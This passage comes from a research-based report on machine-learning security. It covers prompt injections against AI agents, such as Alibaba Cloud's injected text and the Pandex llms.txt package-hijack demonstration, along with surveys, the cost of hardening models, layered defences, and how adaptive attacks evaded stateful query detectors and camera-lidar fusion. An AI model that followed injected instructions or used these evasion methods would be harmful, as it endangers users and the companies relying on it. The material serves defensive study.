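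Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text. It said the developer's rapid requests had triggered a security measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised not to send such prompts again. That explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text in reply to a single request.

Alibaba Cloud's admission makes this one of the best-documented injections outside a laboratory, since there is no doubt about who sent it or what they wanted. The case also shows how hard it is to sort injections by motive. The company said its purpose was defensive, like that of many site owners in the web archives, but it asked for information that a thief would also want. Nobody has shown that any agent supplied the information, and the company has not disclosed whether it received any.

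### Whether anyone has been harmed

The public record therefore contains many attempts but few known results. There is no evidence that the glasses advertisement, the AGENTS.md file or Alibaba Cloud's messages achieved what their senders wanted. By contrast, the criminals who deceived the Chinese tax office with stolen photographs did take money, and both the amount and the victim are known.

Part of the reason may be that attacks on agents rarely succeed. But a successful attack would also be hard to notice. An agent that installs a malicious package uses the same tools as a developer who installs a safe one, and the user has given it permission to use them. An attacker who steals a login token, as the researchers did from Claude Code, can use the account without running malware on the victim's computer. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection, which can see only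 their own customers' machines and have a commercial reason to publicise what they find.

Researchers from the company Pandex got around this problem by acting as an attacker would. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt, which tells AI agents how to use their website or software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the team checked more than 8,000 of these files and found over 200 references to software packages or web domains that were out of date, mistyped or otherwise unclaimed. Anyone could register those names and decide what an agent would download.

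The team registered some of them and uploaded harmless code that sent a signal when it ran. The first signal arrived after four minutes. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* adds that one came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and that several dozen more followed from start-ups and other large companies. The agents that ran the code included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

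This was a demonstration, but it took place on companies' working systems, whereas the earlier experiments had used simulated projects or isolated machines. The researchers only took over the names that the companies' own instructions referred to and injected no text, so resistance to suspicious wording would not have helped.

Mondo reports that the llms.txt file on clerk.com contained a command to install a package that did not exist. An attacker registered the package's name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since fixed the problem, but it is not known whether the malware infected anyone.

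## What companies report, and when hardening a model pays

Companies may know of attacks that never reach a public database, and they decide which threats to spend money defending against. Several research teams have therefore asked the people who build and protect machine-learning systems what they have seen and what worries them.

### What practitioners say

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. The interviewers all worked at Microsoft. At each organisation they spoke to a developer and a security specialist, who were sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems and lacked the tools to do so. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security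 analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. The question was about impact, so the answers don't show which attacks people thought likely. The answers also depend on which organisations were interviewed. Ten of them were cybersecurity companies, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones.

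Some of the security analysts' confidence was misplaced. Many assumed that popular machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow, were already secure against manipulated inputs because large companies had released them. Others left the problem to their machine-learning service provider.

Awareness was also low among the 83 practitioners whom Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. They asked whether participants knew of each of four attacks, including evasion, and had taken measures against it. They briefly explained each attack so that people who knew it by another name would recognise it. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning but was not significantly linked to academic education.

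Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022). The participants often confused attacks on models with other security problems, but they thought about the security of whole workflows, whereas most academic research considers a single model. Thinking about the whole workflow may be more useful to a defender than knowing the names of the attacks.

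The largest of these surveys, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked about incidents as well as opinions. Of the 139 practitioners who answered, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a "circumvention" of their AI systems. The descriptions of these incidents show that far fewer were attacks on models.

| What the 24 respondents described | Replies |
|---|---|
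| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

Even the three replies about evasion are doubtful examples of it. Two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The third described job seekers who sent many applications to work out what a hiring system rewarded.

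The count may also leave out some attacks. In answer to a later question about extracting training data, one participant reported that users had tried different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results to help others get past them. This clearly describes black-box evasion, but it is not among the three because it came up under a different question.

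Grosse and colleagues then described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked why it was or wasn't relevant. The most common reasons for dismissing evasion were that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs (11 replies) and that the attack did not fit the application (10). Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. These arguments are reasonable if the facts are right, but in five other replies, respondents mistook evasion for tampering with training data.

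The team also included an invented threat, in which altered training data would delete the model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real threats, but some still reported high concern. A high rating for a real attack may therefore partly reflect how alarming its description sounds.

The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), adds little about present-day companies. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference, and spent the other half of the study testing security exercises on university students. The professionals' concern about attacks on models had a statistically significant link to work experience in security (p = 0.035) but not in machine learning (p = 0.056). With 12 people and several such tests, the difference between those results means very little.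 Still, Grosse and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger sample, where people who knew more about attacks on models were more concerned about them.

None of these samples is random. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined because they felt they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant. The sample may therefore overrepresent people interested in the subject.

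The surveys are good evidence about companies' awareness and priorities, but not about safety. A company can report only the attacks it notices, and Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect an attack on a model. Few reports could therefore mean that attacks are rare or that nobody is looking for them. Low awareness doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable either, since an attacker may be unable to reach an internal model.

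### An argument about priorities at Sophos

Some people who know about adversarial examples still give them a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a public exchange from July 2022 that began when Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the AI team of the antivirus company Sophos, wrote that they were not a first priority there. Konstantin Berlin, who headed the team, explained that detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. He thought optimising an adversarial example was easy compared with building a tool that produces many varied files with no telltale feature in common. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale.

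Battista Biggio, whose early work on malicious PDFs helped found the field, replied that he had never claimed to bypass a full antivirus product. He wanted to show that some detectors, such as neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, are much less secure than others and need improvement.

Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides have a point because each has a different attacker in mind. Berlin describes criminals who send malware to large numbers of people, while many research papers assume a careful attacker who tries to stay unnoticed. His argument is much weaker when the attacker needs to get a single file into a single company. It is also a vendor's prediction about its own product, and the exchange includes no test of it.

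### The break-even point

Berlin's reasoning is economic, and Raff and colleagues put a similar argument into a formula. They ask how much ordinary accuracy a company should be willing to lose in exchange for a hardened model. The formula uses five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- z is the accuracy lost through hardening, so the hardened model's accuracy is A − z.
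- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an error on an ordinary input.
- cₐ is the cost of an error on an attack.

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that an attack on the hardened model works no better than chance. The hardened model therefore makes errors at its usual rate, 1 − A + z, on attacks and ordinary inputs alike. The two models cost the same when

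cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

The left side is the average cost per input with the ordinary model, and the right side is the cost with the hardened one.

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, every attack succeeds and all errors are equally harmful. Out of 10,000 inputs, the model makes 495 errors on the 9,900 ordinary inputs and 100 on the attacks, for a total of 595. The hardened model breaks even if it also makes 595 errors, which is an accuracy of 94.05%, or 0.95 percentage points lower. In general, when all errors are equally harmful, the break-even loss of accuracy is z = pA, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary model's accuracy.

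Hardening usually reduces accuracy by more than that. The hardened CIFAR-10 models discussed earlier were about 8 points less accurate on average than the same networks without hardening. If errors on attacks and on ordinary inputs are equally harmful, such a loss would be justified for a 95% accurate model only if at least 8.4% of its inputs were attacks. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies not to build a robust model.

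### When an attack costs more than an ordinary error

Raff and colleagues themselves call the assumption of equal costs unrealistic. In their example, a system approves loans. If it wrongly approves an ordinary applicant, the person may return the money, or a court may order repayment. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate, so wrongly approving one could cost orders of magnitude more.

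To see how much this matters, cancel the terms that appear on both sides of the break-even equation and collect the rest:

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is what hardening saves on attacks, and the right side is what it adds in ordinary errors. Solving for z gives

z = p·cₐ·A / (cₙ(1 − p) + p·cₐ).

If an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then with A = 95% and p = 1%,

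z = 0.01 × 100 × 0.95 / (0.99 + 1) ≈ 0.48.

The hardened model can now lose about 48 points and still break even, compared with less than one before. The table gives the break-even loss for other cases, all with A = 95%.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack error costs 10 times as much | Attack error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 0.9 points |
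| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |

When attacks are rare, whether hardening pays depends almost entirely on the attack rate multiplied by the cost ratio. A company that faces one attack in 1,000 inputs, each 100 times as costly as an ordinary error, is in nearly the same position as one that faces one in 100, each ten times as costly. Either company could just about justify an accuracy loss of 8 points. The general advice against hardening therefore holds only when this product is small, and a company has to estimate both numbers before applying it.

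The paper's second equation is missing a z, and its third has a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the published results for equal costs are correct. Raff and colleagues then write, incorrectly, that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the standard model is least accurate. Their first equation implies the opposite. The saving on attacks is cₐp(A − z), which grows with the standard model's accuracy, A, because an inaccurate model would get many of the attacked inputs wrong even without the attack.

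### Assumptions that favour hardening

The formula favours the hardened model, partly because it assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded 33% of the time or less. If attacks succeed 33% of the time, the break-even loss at p = 1% falls from 0.95 to 0.28 points at equal costs, and from 47.7 to 14.1 points at a cost ratio of 100.

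It also assumes that hardening eliminates the attacker's advantage. No current method does this even within the usual perturbation budgets, and an attacker who can ignore those budgets may fool the hardened model as often as the ordinary one. Hardening would then not reduce losses from attacks, and any accuracy given up for it would bring no benefit.

Training costs raise the threshold further. Raff and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model can cost up to $100,000 to train and that a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. That multiple seems high for adversarial training alone, since the CIFAR-10 scaling study put a hardened training step at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. But the best models in that study also used far more training data.

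The published formula compares the extra training cost with the cost of errors per input, so the company must first divide the training cost by the number of inputs the model will handle. Suppose hardening costs an extra $10 million and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, with p = 1%, A = 95% and equal error costs. The hardened model then makes 45 fewer errors per 10,000 inputs. Over a million inputs it avoids 4,500 errors, so hardening pays only if each error costs more than $2,200. Over a billion inputs, that figure falls to about $2.20. A large online service can therefore justify hardening much more easily than a small company with the same attack rate.

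The formula also adds up losses as if each attack were a separate event, but some attackers need only one success. Against them, hardening delays the loss more than it prevents it. The hardened model in the first example still makes errors on 5.95% of attacked inputs, so an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 12 independent attempts.

### Attackers change the attack rate

The hardest number to estimate is p. A company can do so by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which Raff and colleagues recommend anyway. If 3,000 checked inputs contain no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about 0.1% of inputs during the period sampled. This works only if the people checking can recognise an attack, and the rate may change later.

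The attack rate can change because attackers respond to what they find. Apruzzese and colleagues describe attackers as weighing costs against benefits, and want threat models to include estimates of both before anyone chooses a defence. Suppose a company measures p = 0.1% and estimates a cost ratio of 10. Its break-even loss is 0.9 points, so it rejects a hardened model that would lose two. If somebody then publishes an easy way to fool the ordinary model and attacks become ten times as common, the break-even loss rises to 8.7 points, and the hardened model would have been the better choice. The measured rate may have been low only because nobody had yet found an easy attack.

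Hardening can also change the rate. It may drive some attackers away, a benefit the formula leaves out. Others will switch to a different route, such as a stolen password, and the company may suffer the same loss even though its model now gives the right answers. A fixed p can therefore understate or overstate what a company gains.

Predicting how attackers will respond requires a realistic measure of the effort an attack takes. Researchers often count queries to the model, but the results of the four teams that evaded every detector in the 2021 phishing contest show that this count can be misleading.

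| Place | Queries | People | First and last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 2 | Days 31 and 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not known | Days 31 and 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 1 | Days 5 and 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not known | Days 17 and 42 |

The winners' attack used 47% fewer queries than the third-placed contestant's, but they probably spent much more time on it. Counting both winners for all 42 days gives 84 person-days, seven times the 12 for the third-placed contestant, who worked alone. That is an upper estimate, because nobody recorded how many hours they worked. Even if the winners did nothing before their first submission on day 31, their total would be about twice the third-placed contestant's.

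The fourth team, by contrast, used over 30 times as many queries as the winners, but Apruzzese and colleagues think it automated them and needed little human effort. Its attack could take the least work of the four for a criminal with a script and no limit on queries.

The contest rewarded low query counts, so the winners had a reason to spend more time to use fewer queries. From day 12, they could also see on the public leaderboard that 608 queries were enough. Real phishers have neither this incentive nor this information. The results don't measure how much effort it takes to evade a commercial detector, but they do show that an attack with few queries can require weeks of expert work, while one with many queries can require little effort.

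### Who bears the loss, and who should harden

The cost of a successful attack also depends on whose losses are counted. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine a developer whose malware detector misses ransomware, which then locks a customer's files. If the customer pays the ransom, that money goes to the attacker. The developer may lose almost nothing, because its contract limits its liability or an insurer pays, and it might even earn money by helping with the recovery. The developer decides whether to harden the model, and it may use a much smaller cₐ than its customers would. It can therefore have sound financial reasons not to harden a model even when that decision is bad for the people who rely on it.

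Raff and colleagues do not extend their advice to everyone. They single out three groups for whom robustness should be a primary concern:

- *Governments and their suppliers*, because hostile states can pursue many kinds of attack at once.
- *Banks and other high-value targets*, because the possible reward attracts constant attacks.
- *Companies whose models become part of other companies' products*, because an attacker who compromises one supplier can reach all of its customers.

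These groups have a high attack rate, a high cost per successful attack, or both, so the general formula fits these exceptions better than the equal-cost version does. The researchers also include models whose details have already leaked and models that customers can take apart, as in the Cylance case. They expect hospitals to face less risk for now, because criminals can make money from them more easily with ransomware.

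*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* is less dismissive than its title suggests. It rates evasion by an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the model as "realistic", a category in which it says a robust model would be an important defence. That rating rests on its authors' judgement of whether each quantity is low, medium or high, not on measured values. For companies in the three groups, the paper recommends listing every model in use and the plausible attacks on it, then hardening only the models at the highest risk. The list would also give a company much of what it needs to estimate p and cₐ for its own systems.

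## Protecting classifiers with layers, query limits and redundant sensors

A company can protect the system around a model whether or not it hardens the model itself, and some attacks will succeed even against a hardened model. The designer assumes that an attacker can fool the classifier, and tries to limit the attacker's access to it, the feedback they get, the reward for success and the damage that follows.

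Suppose an online shop uses an image classifier to approve refunds from photographs of damaged goods. Its expected loss to one fraudster is

n × s × c,

where n is the number of attempts, s the chance that each one succeeds and c the cost of each success. With 100 attempts, a 10% success rate and refunds of $200, the shop loses $2,000. A model-level defence tries to lower s. The shop could instead accept only five photographs per customer and send any claim above $50 to a member of staff. If the staff catch the false claims, the fraudster can gain at most $50 each time, and the expected loss falls to 5 × 0.1 × $50 = $25, although the classifier is no better than before.

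The saving depends on the weakest of these limits. A fraudster who opens 20 accounts can again make 100 attempts, and the expected loss rises to $500.

### Advice from a security review at Microsoft

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, argue for this approach from experience. With full access, they looked for ways to attack machine-learning systems at Microsoft that had millions of users. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security. Designers can rarely make a system impossible to break, so they look for small defensive measures that make attacks disproportionately harder.

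Evtimov and colleagues observed that attacks seldom worked the first time, even when the attacker knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that after several "wrong" inputs, a system should stop processing inputs and revealing its answers, much as a phone locks after too many wrong passcodes.

Another recommended defence is to use inputs that are hard to falsify. An attacker who can upload a file to an image service can replace the whole picture, while one who has to fool a camera needs a physical object or a projector, and usually more expertise.

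A third recommendation is to use several models that check one another. But many of the flaws the team found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of different models. When a model meant to stop invalid inputs failed, the models after it received inputs they could not handle, and their odd behaviour gave the attacker useful information. Making each model more accurate did not fix these flaws. An extra model therefore adds protection only if the designer has worked out what happens when that model fails.

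The paper is a design argument that reports no success rates from before and after a change and does not name the product. Its recommendations are plausible because they come from people who attacked real systems, but a reader can't tell how much any of the recommendations helps. Evtimov and colleagues expect these short-term measures to work only for a limited time.

Raff and colleagues recommend similar measures against evasion, each of which leaves the attacker some way around it.

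| Measure | Intended effect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require a credit card or an access key | Makes the model harder to reach | Stolen cards and hijacked accounts |
| Add hand-written rules to the model's decision | Forces the attacker to satisfy both | A rule that attackers can easily guess adds little |
| Retrain the model regularly | Makes finished attacks expire | Some attacks also work on the new model |
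| Check a random sample of predictions by hand | Shows how common attacks are | Finds attacks only after they have happened |

Retraining is probably the weakest of these defences. Raff and colleagues give quarterly retraining as an example and admit that it is slow. An attack prepared in an afternoon could remain useful for months. A new model may not stop an old attack either, since attacks on Gmail's file-type detector often transferred between separately trained copies.

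Checks on predictions are more useful when the company also knows something about its customers. Raff and colleagues imagine a user of a translation service who appears to live in France but queries many language pairs, none of which includes French. The user could be copying the model, or could be a translator whose clients don't need French. Raff and colleagues leave it to the company to decide whether to act automatically, since acting on a false alarm would inconvenience an honest customer. They did not test any of the measures.

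### Facebook's four layers

Facebook's defences against spam show what such a design looks like at full scale. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers that an attacker has to get past:

1. *Automation:* is a program performing the action? This layer covers visitors who haven't logged in as well as users who have, and it blocks rapid, repeated queries.
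2. *Access:* did the account get its permission to post legitimately? Fake and hijacked accounts are behind most malicious activity.
3. *Activity:* does the account behave like an ordinary user's? Spammers differ in how they connect with other people, which actions they take and how fast they take them.
4. *Application:* does the content itself break the rules, for example on nudity or hate speech?

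The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. Facebook regards them as the last line of defence. If the other layers work well, most of the violations that reach the classifiers come from real people acting on a small scale.

A spammer who fails doesn't learn which layer stopped them. The layers also influence one another. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious with low confidence, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions. A separate component then chooses the response, which might be to remove the post, ban the account, ask the user to solve a puzzle, or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses on different occasions.

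Black-box attacks face a serious obstacle when some of the classifier's answers reflect something other than the content, such as the account's reputation. Many of these attacks locate the boundary between "blocked" and "allowed" by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie, and a single misleading answer sends the search into the wrong half. If 10% of answers are misleading, the chance that ten halvings in a row all go the right way is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

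The attacker can send each query five times and take the majority answer, which raises that chance to about 92% if the misleading answers are independent. But this takes five times as many posts, and the repetition may look like automation. If the account has a bad reputation, all five answers may be misleading for the same reason. Each halving also depends on the previous result, so if a response takes a day, ten halvings take ten days. A complete attack may need hundreds of steps.

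Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how many attacks each layer stops, so the benefit of the layers together is unknown. They also warn against assuming that a complex system is secure, and point to the crude tricks in their phishing study.

### How much several layers add

Take three layers that let through 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that passes all three is

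0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

If the layers' errors are independent, then out of 1,000 attacks, 100 pass the first layer, 20 of those pass the second, and 6 of those pass the third. But the errors may not be independent. If the other two layers also miss the 100 attacks that pass the first, all 100 get through. The combined pass rate can therefore be as high as 10%, the rate of the best single layer, in which case the other two layers add nothing. It can also be as low as zero, if no attack passes all three.

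The general rule uses conditional probabilities:

P(pass all) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1) × P(pass 3, given 1 and 2).

Suppose 10% of attacks pass the first layer, half of those also pass the second, and 60% of those pass the third. Then 3% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6) pass all three, five times the 0.6% for independent layers. For an even chance of success, an attacker who makes independent attempts needs about 115 at a 0.6% pass rate, about 23 at 3%, and about seven at 10%, the rate for the first layer alone.

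To estimate how often attacks get past every layer, a company has to send the same attacks through all of them. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results assumes that the layers fail independently, which is what the test should check. Even a combined test gives only an average over the attacks used, and an attacker who finds one input that passes every layer can reuse it until the company notices.

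Facebook's layers examine different things, which is a good reason to expect them to fail somewhat independently. Altering a picture to fool a nudity detector, for example, doesn't make a new account look established. But the first three layers all look for behaviour that is unusual for an ordinary user. Someone who takes over a genuine account and posts slowly by hand might pass all three, leaving only the content classifier to stop them.

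### Detecting the search for an adversarial example

Black-box attacks usually send many slightly different versions of the same input. A stateful detector records earlier queries and looks for this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, proposed the idea because defences against white-box attackers had kept failing. Their detector uses a neural network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, measures its average distance from the account's 50 most similar earlier queries, and bans the account if that distance is too small.

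The weakness of this design is that it keeps a separate record for each account, so an attacker can spread the queries over several. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compare every query with those from all accounts. Their detector works as follows:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that many small changes disappear.
2. It cuts the image into segments and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that changes completely if its input changes at all, and from which nobody can feasibly work out the input.
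3. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It rejects the query if more than about half of the codes match those of an earlier query.

A small alteration to a picture leaves many of its segments the same after rounding, so the two versions share much of their fingerprint. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks that normally take thousands of queries, and it detected most of them within two to six queries. Detecting one attack, which starts from a different picture and works back towards the original, took up to about 40. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker carried on from new accounts.

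Blacklight can't keep fingerprints forever, so it clears them periodically. According to its designers, an attacker who waited for each daily reset before continuing would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

### How attackers got past the detectors

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that an attacker can learn from each rejection that the latest query was too similar to an earlier one. Their attack uses these rejections to estimate how far apart queries have to be, then keeps them just beyond that distance as it searches. They applied the method to six existing attacks and tested them on four detectors, which stayed active throughout.

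| Detector and task | Success of the ordinary attack | Success of the adapted attack | Average queries when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0% | 100% | 675 |
| Blacklight and PIHA together, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 95% | 205 |

PIHA is a similar detector for images, and IIoT-SDA is one for malware. The table gives one of the most successful attacks in each case. Others did worse, such as an adapted attack on Blacklight with ImageNet pictures that succeeded only 38% of the time, but a real attacker can choose the best method available.

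The last row tests layering directly. The two detectors measure similarity in different ways, yet combining them lowered the best attack success rate only from 99% to 95%. The attack targets the pair as a single system, searching for queries that both accept, so the success rates against each detector can't be multiplied as they could if the layers were independent.

A stricter threshold did not solve the problem either. When Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false alarm rate on about a million ordinary images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million legitimate queries a day, that would raise the number wrongly rejected from 2,000 to 9,000.

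Some attacks also need too few queries to be caught by any detector that relies on query history. With Blacklight running, one attack that slightly rotated or shifted each query fooled the CIFAR-10 model on 33% of images after an average of two queries. Transfer attacks don't need to search for an adversarial example by querying the target, so a stateful detector has no series of queries to detect. The 2019 proposal recommended combining stateful detection with a separate defence against transfer attacks.

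### When a flagged query costs more than an ordinary one

Feng and colleagues estimated that their attacks would add from under $1 to about $18 to an attacker's bill, at the prices companies charge for access to image classifiers. Fees are the right measure for a service that sells such access, but on a social network, losing accounts may matter more to the attacker.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore separate the two costs:

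cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Q_total is the number of queries and c₀ the basic cost of each. Q_flagged is the number the system classifies as forbidden, and c_flagged is the extra penalty for each one, such as a step towards suspension. In tests of existing attacks, half or more of the queries would have been flagged. The attack with the fewest queries, RayS, typically made 328, of which 244 would have been flagged. If a platform closes an account after ten violations, that attack needs 25 accounts to produce one picture.

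Attackers can reduce this number by making more queries that aren't flagged. Suppose there are 100 steps from an innocent picture to a forbidden one, and the boundary between "allowed" and "flagged" lies somewhere along them. Repeatedly halving the range finds the boundary in about seven queries, roughly half of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the innocent end may take nearly 100 queries, but only the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues used this kind of trade to cut the flagged queries of several attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS would need about 10 to 12 accounts instead of 25.

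An attack that reduces flagged queries can need so many more unflagged ones that it isn't worthwhile. One such attack made up to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries as the original. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives an example based on the social network X, where an account can make 2,400 posts a day and faces suspension after roughly five to ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged and a million unflagged posts would use up about 10 accounts through violations. The unflagged posts would take another 400 or so accounts if the attacker opened a new one at every daily limit instead of waiting.

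Salmani and colleagues adjust the search to the ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged queries. When a flagged query costs as much as nine unflagged ones, their method tests a point one-tenth of the way along the remaining range instead of halfway. Their attacks improved on earlier ones by up to 40% in some settings. Their tests used standard image classifiers, and the example from X is a calculation, so neither shows how X would respond to a real attempt.

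These results make account checks more important than the query count suggests. A limit of ten violations is a small obstacle if new accounts cost a few cents, but a large one if each account requires a verified identity. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on the system's access layer.

### A newer detector and its false alarms

Honest traffic can also contain similar queries. A fixed security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, and a detector that looks only for similarity will treat them as an attack. To address this, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second stage that examines the classifier's confidence scores over a run of at least 15 similar queries. The scores tend to follow a trend during an attack, because each query depends on the earlier answers, while the scores for camera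 pictures should vary without one.

They tested the design on a stream of harmless images mixed with the first 50 queries of each attack. The figures are averages over five attacks.

| Detector | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
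| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false-alarm rate in this test is more than 150 times the 0.2% that Feng and colleagues measured. The difference is mainly due to the traffic, as camera pictures made up about 29% of the harmless images and caused most of the false alarms. A company therefore has to measure false alarms on its own users' queries. The paper also gives two conflicting definitions of its false-alarm rate, and only one of them, the share of harmless queries that were flagged, fits the results.

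In a further test, the two-stage detector raised no alarm on 300 harmless sequences, 100 of which consisted of successive camera pictures. This is encouraging, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The second stage also cannot stop an attack that finishes in fewer than 15 queries.

Lee and colleagues report that their detector also resists the adaptive attack that defeated Blacklight. The detector rounds pixel values with a secret random element, so an attacker learns less from each rejection about how different the next query has to be. This evidence comes from the detector's designers, and their adaptive test concerns the similarity stage. An attacker who knew about the second stage might also try to disguise the trend in the scores. Blacklight's designers had also reported that it resisted several countermeasures, before outsiders found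 one that worked. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that researchers can measure how well such a defence balances security against accuracy only if they test it against an attacker who adapts properly.

### Cameras, lidar and checks between them

A car can't ban the person who put a sticker on a road sign, but it can compare information from several sources. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Evtimov and colleagues mention an attack that projected images of pedestrians and road signs to make a car stop or leave its lane. Lidar should find only flat road where the camera detects a projected pedestrian.

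Lidar helps much less with an altered stop sign. It can confirm that there is a flat panel on a post, but it can't reliably read what is printed on it. To catch the attack, a second sensor has to measure the property the attacker is falsifying. For a stop sign, a map that records the junction may be a better check than another view of the sign.

The rule for combining the sensors' outputs also matters. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling the camera and, independently, a 20% chance of fooling the lidar, whether the aim is to hide a real object or fake one.

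| Rule | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Report an object if either sensor detects it | 6% | 44% |
| Report an object only if both detect it | 44% | 6% |

The attacker has to fool both sensors in the 6% cases and only one in the 44% cases. A designer who fears collisions will choose the first rule and accept more unnecessary braking. More complex systems weigh the sensors' evidence instead of using a fixed rule, but their designers still have to choose which error to avoid.

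Redundant sensors also rely on the weak assumption that their failures are independent. Two sensors do not multiply the protection if one object can fool both. Evtimov and colleagues noted that researchers had already made objects that mislead lidar, though these were more conspicuous and harder to manufacture than printed patches. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, then designed solid objects whose shape misleads both sensors at once. Their attack on the fusion software of open-source driving systems succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in simulation it made a car running one such system hit the object in every run. Lidar still makes attacks harder, since a shaped object takes more work to make than a sticker.

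Comparing classifications across video frames is cheaper because it needs no new hardware. Evtimov and colleagues observed that classifications of physical adversarial examples vary greatly from one frame to the next, and they suggest treating this variation as a possible sign of attack. Even at the stop-sign stickers' 84.8% success rate in the drive-by test, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 20 independent frames would be classified differently.

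That figure is useful only when compared with the rate for unaltered signs, because detectors also change their answers when a sign is distant, badly lit or partly hidden. Evtimov and colleagues do not make that comparison. An attacker could also optimise the pattern to keep the detector's answers steady, which would make the attack harder to notice, though more difficult to design.

### Handing control to a fallback

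Once a check finds a disagreement, the system has to respond. One established approach, which control engineers call a simplex architecture, pairs a capable but unpredictable controller with a simpler one that they can analyse thoroughly. In a car, the simpler controller might slow the car to a stop. A monitor switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep the car safe.

The main attraction of a monitor with a fallback action is that engineers do not have to prove anything about the neural network. They must still show that the monitor notices danger in time and that the fallback action is safe. The monitor also needs information that the attacker has not falsified, which the lane-departure warning lacked in the lane-centring attack on the Toyota Camry.

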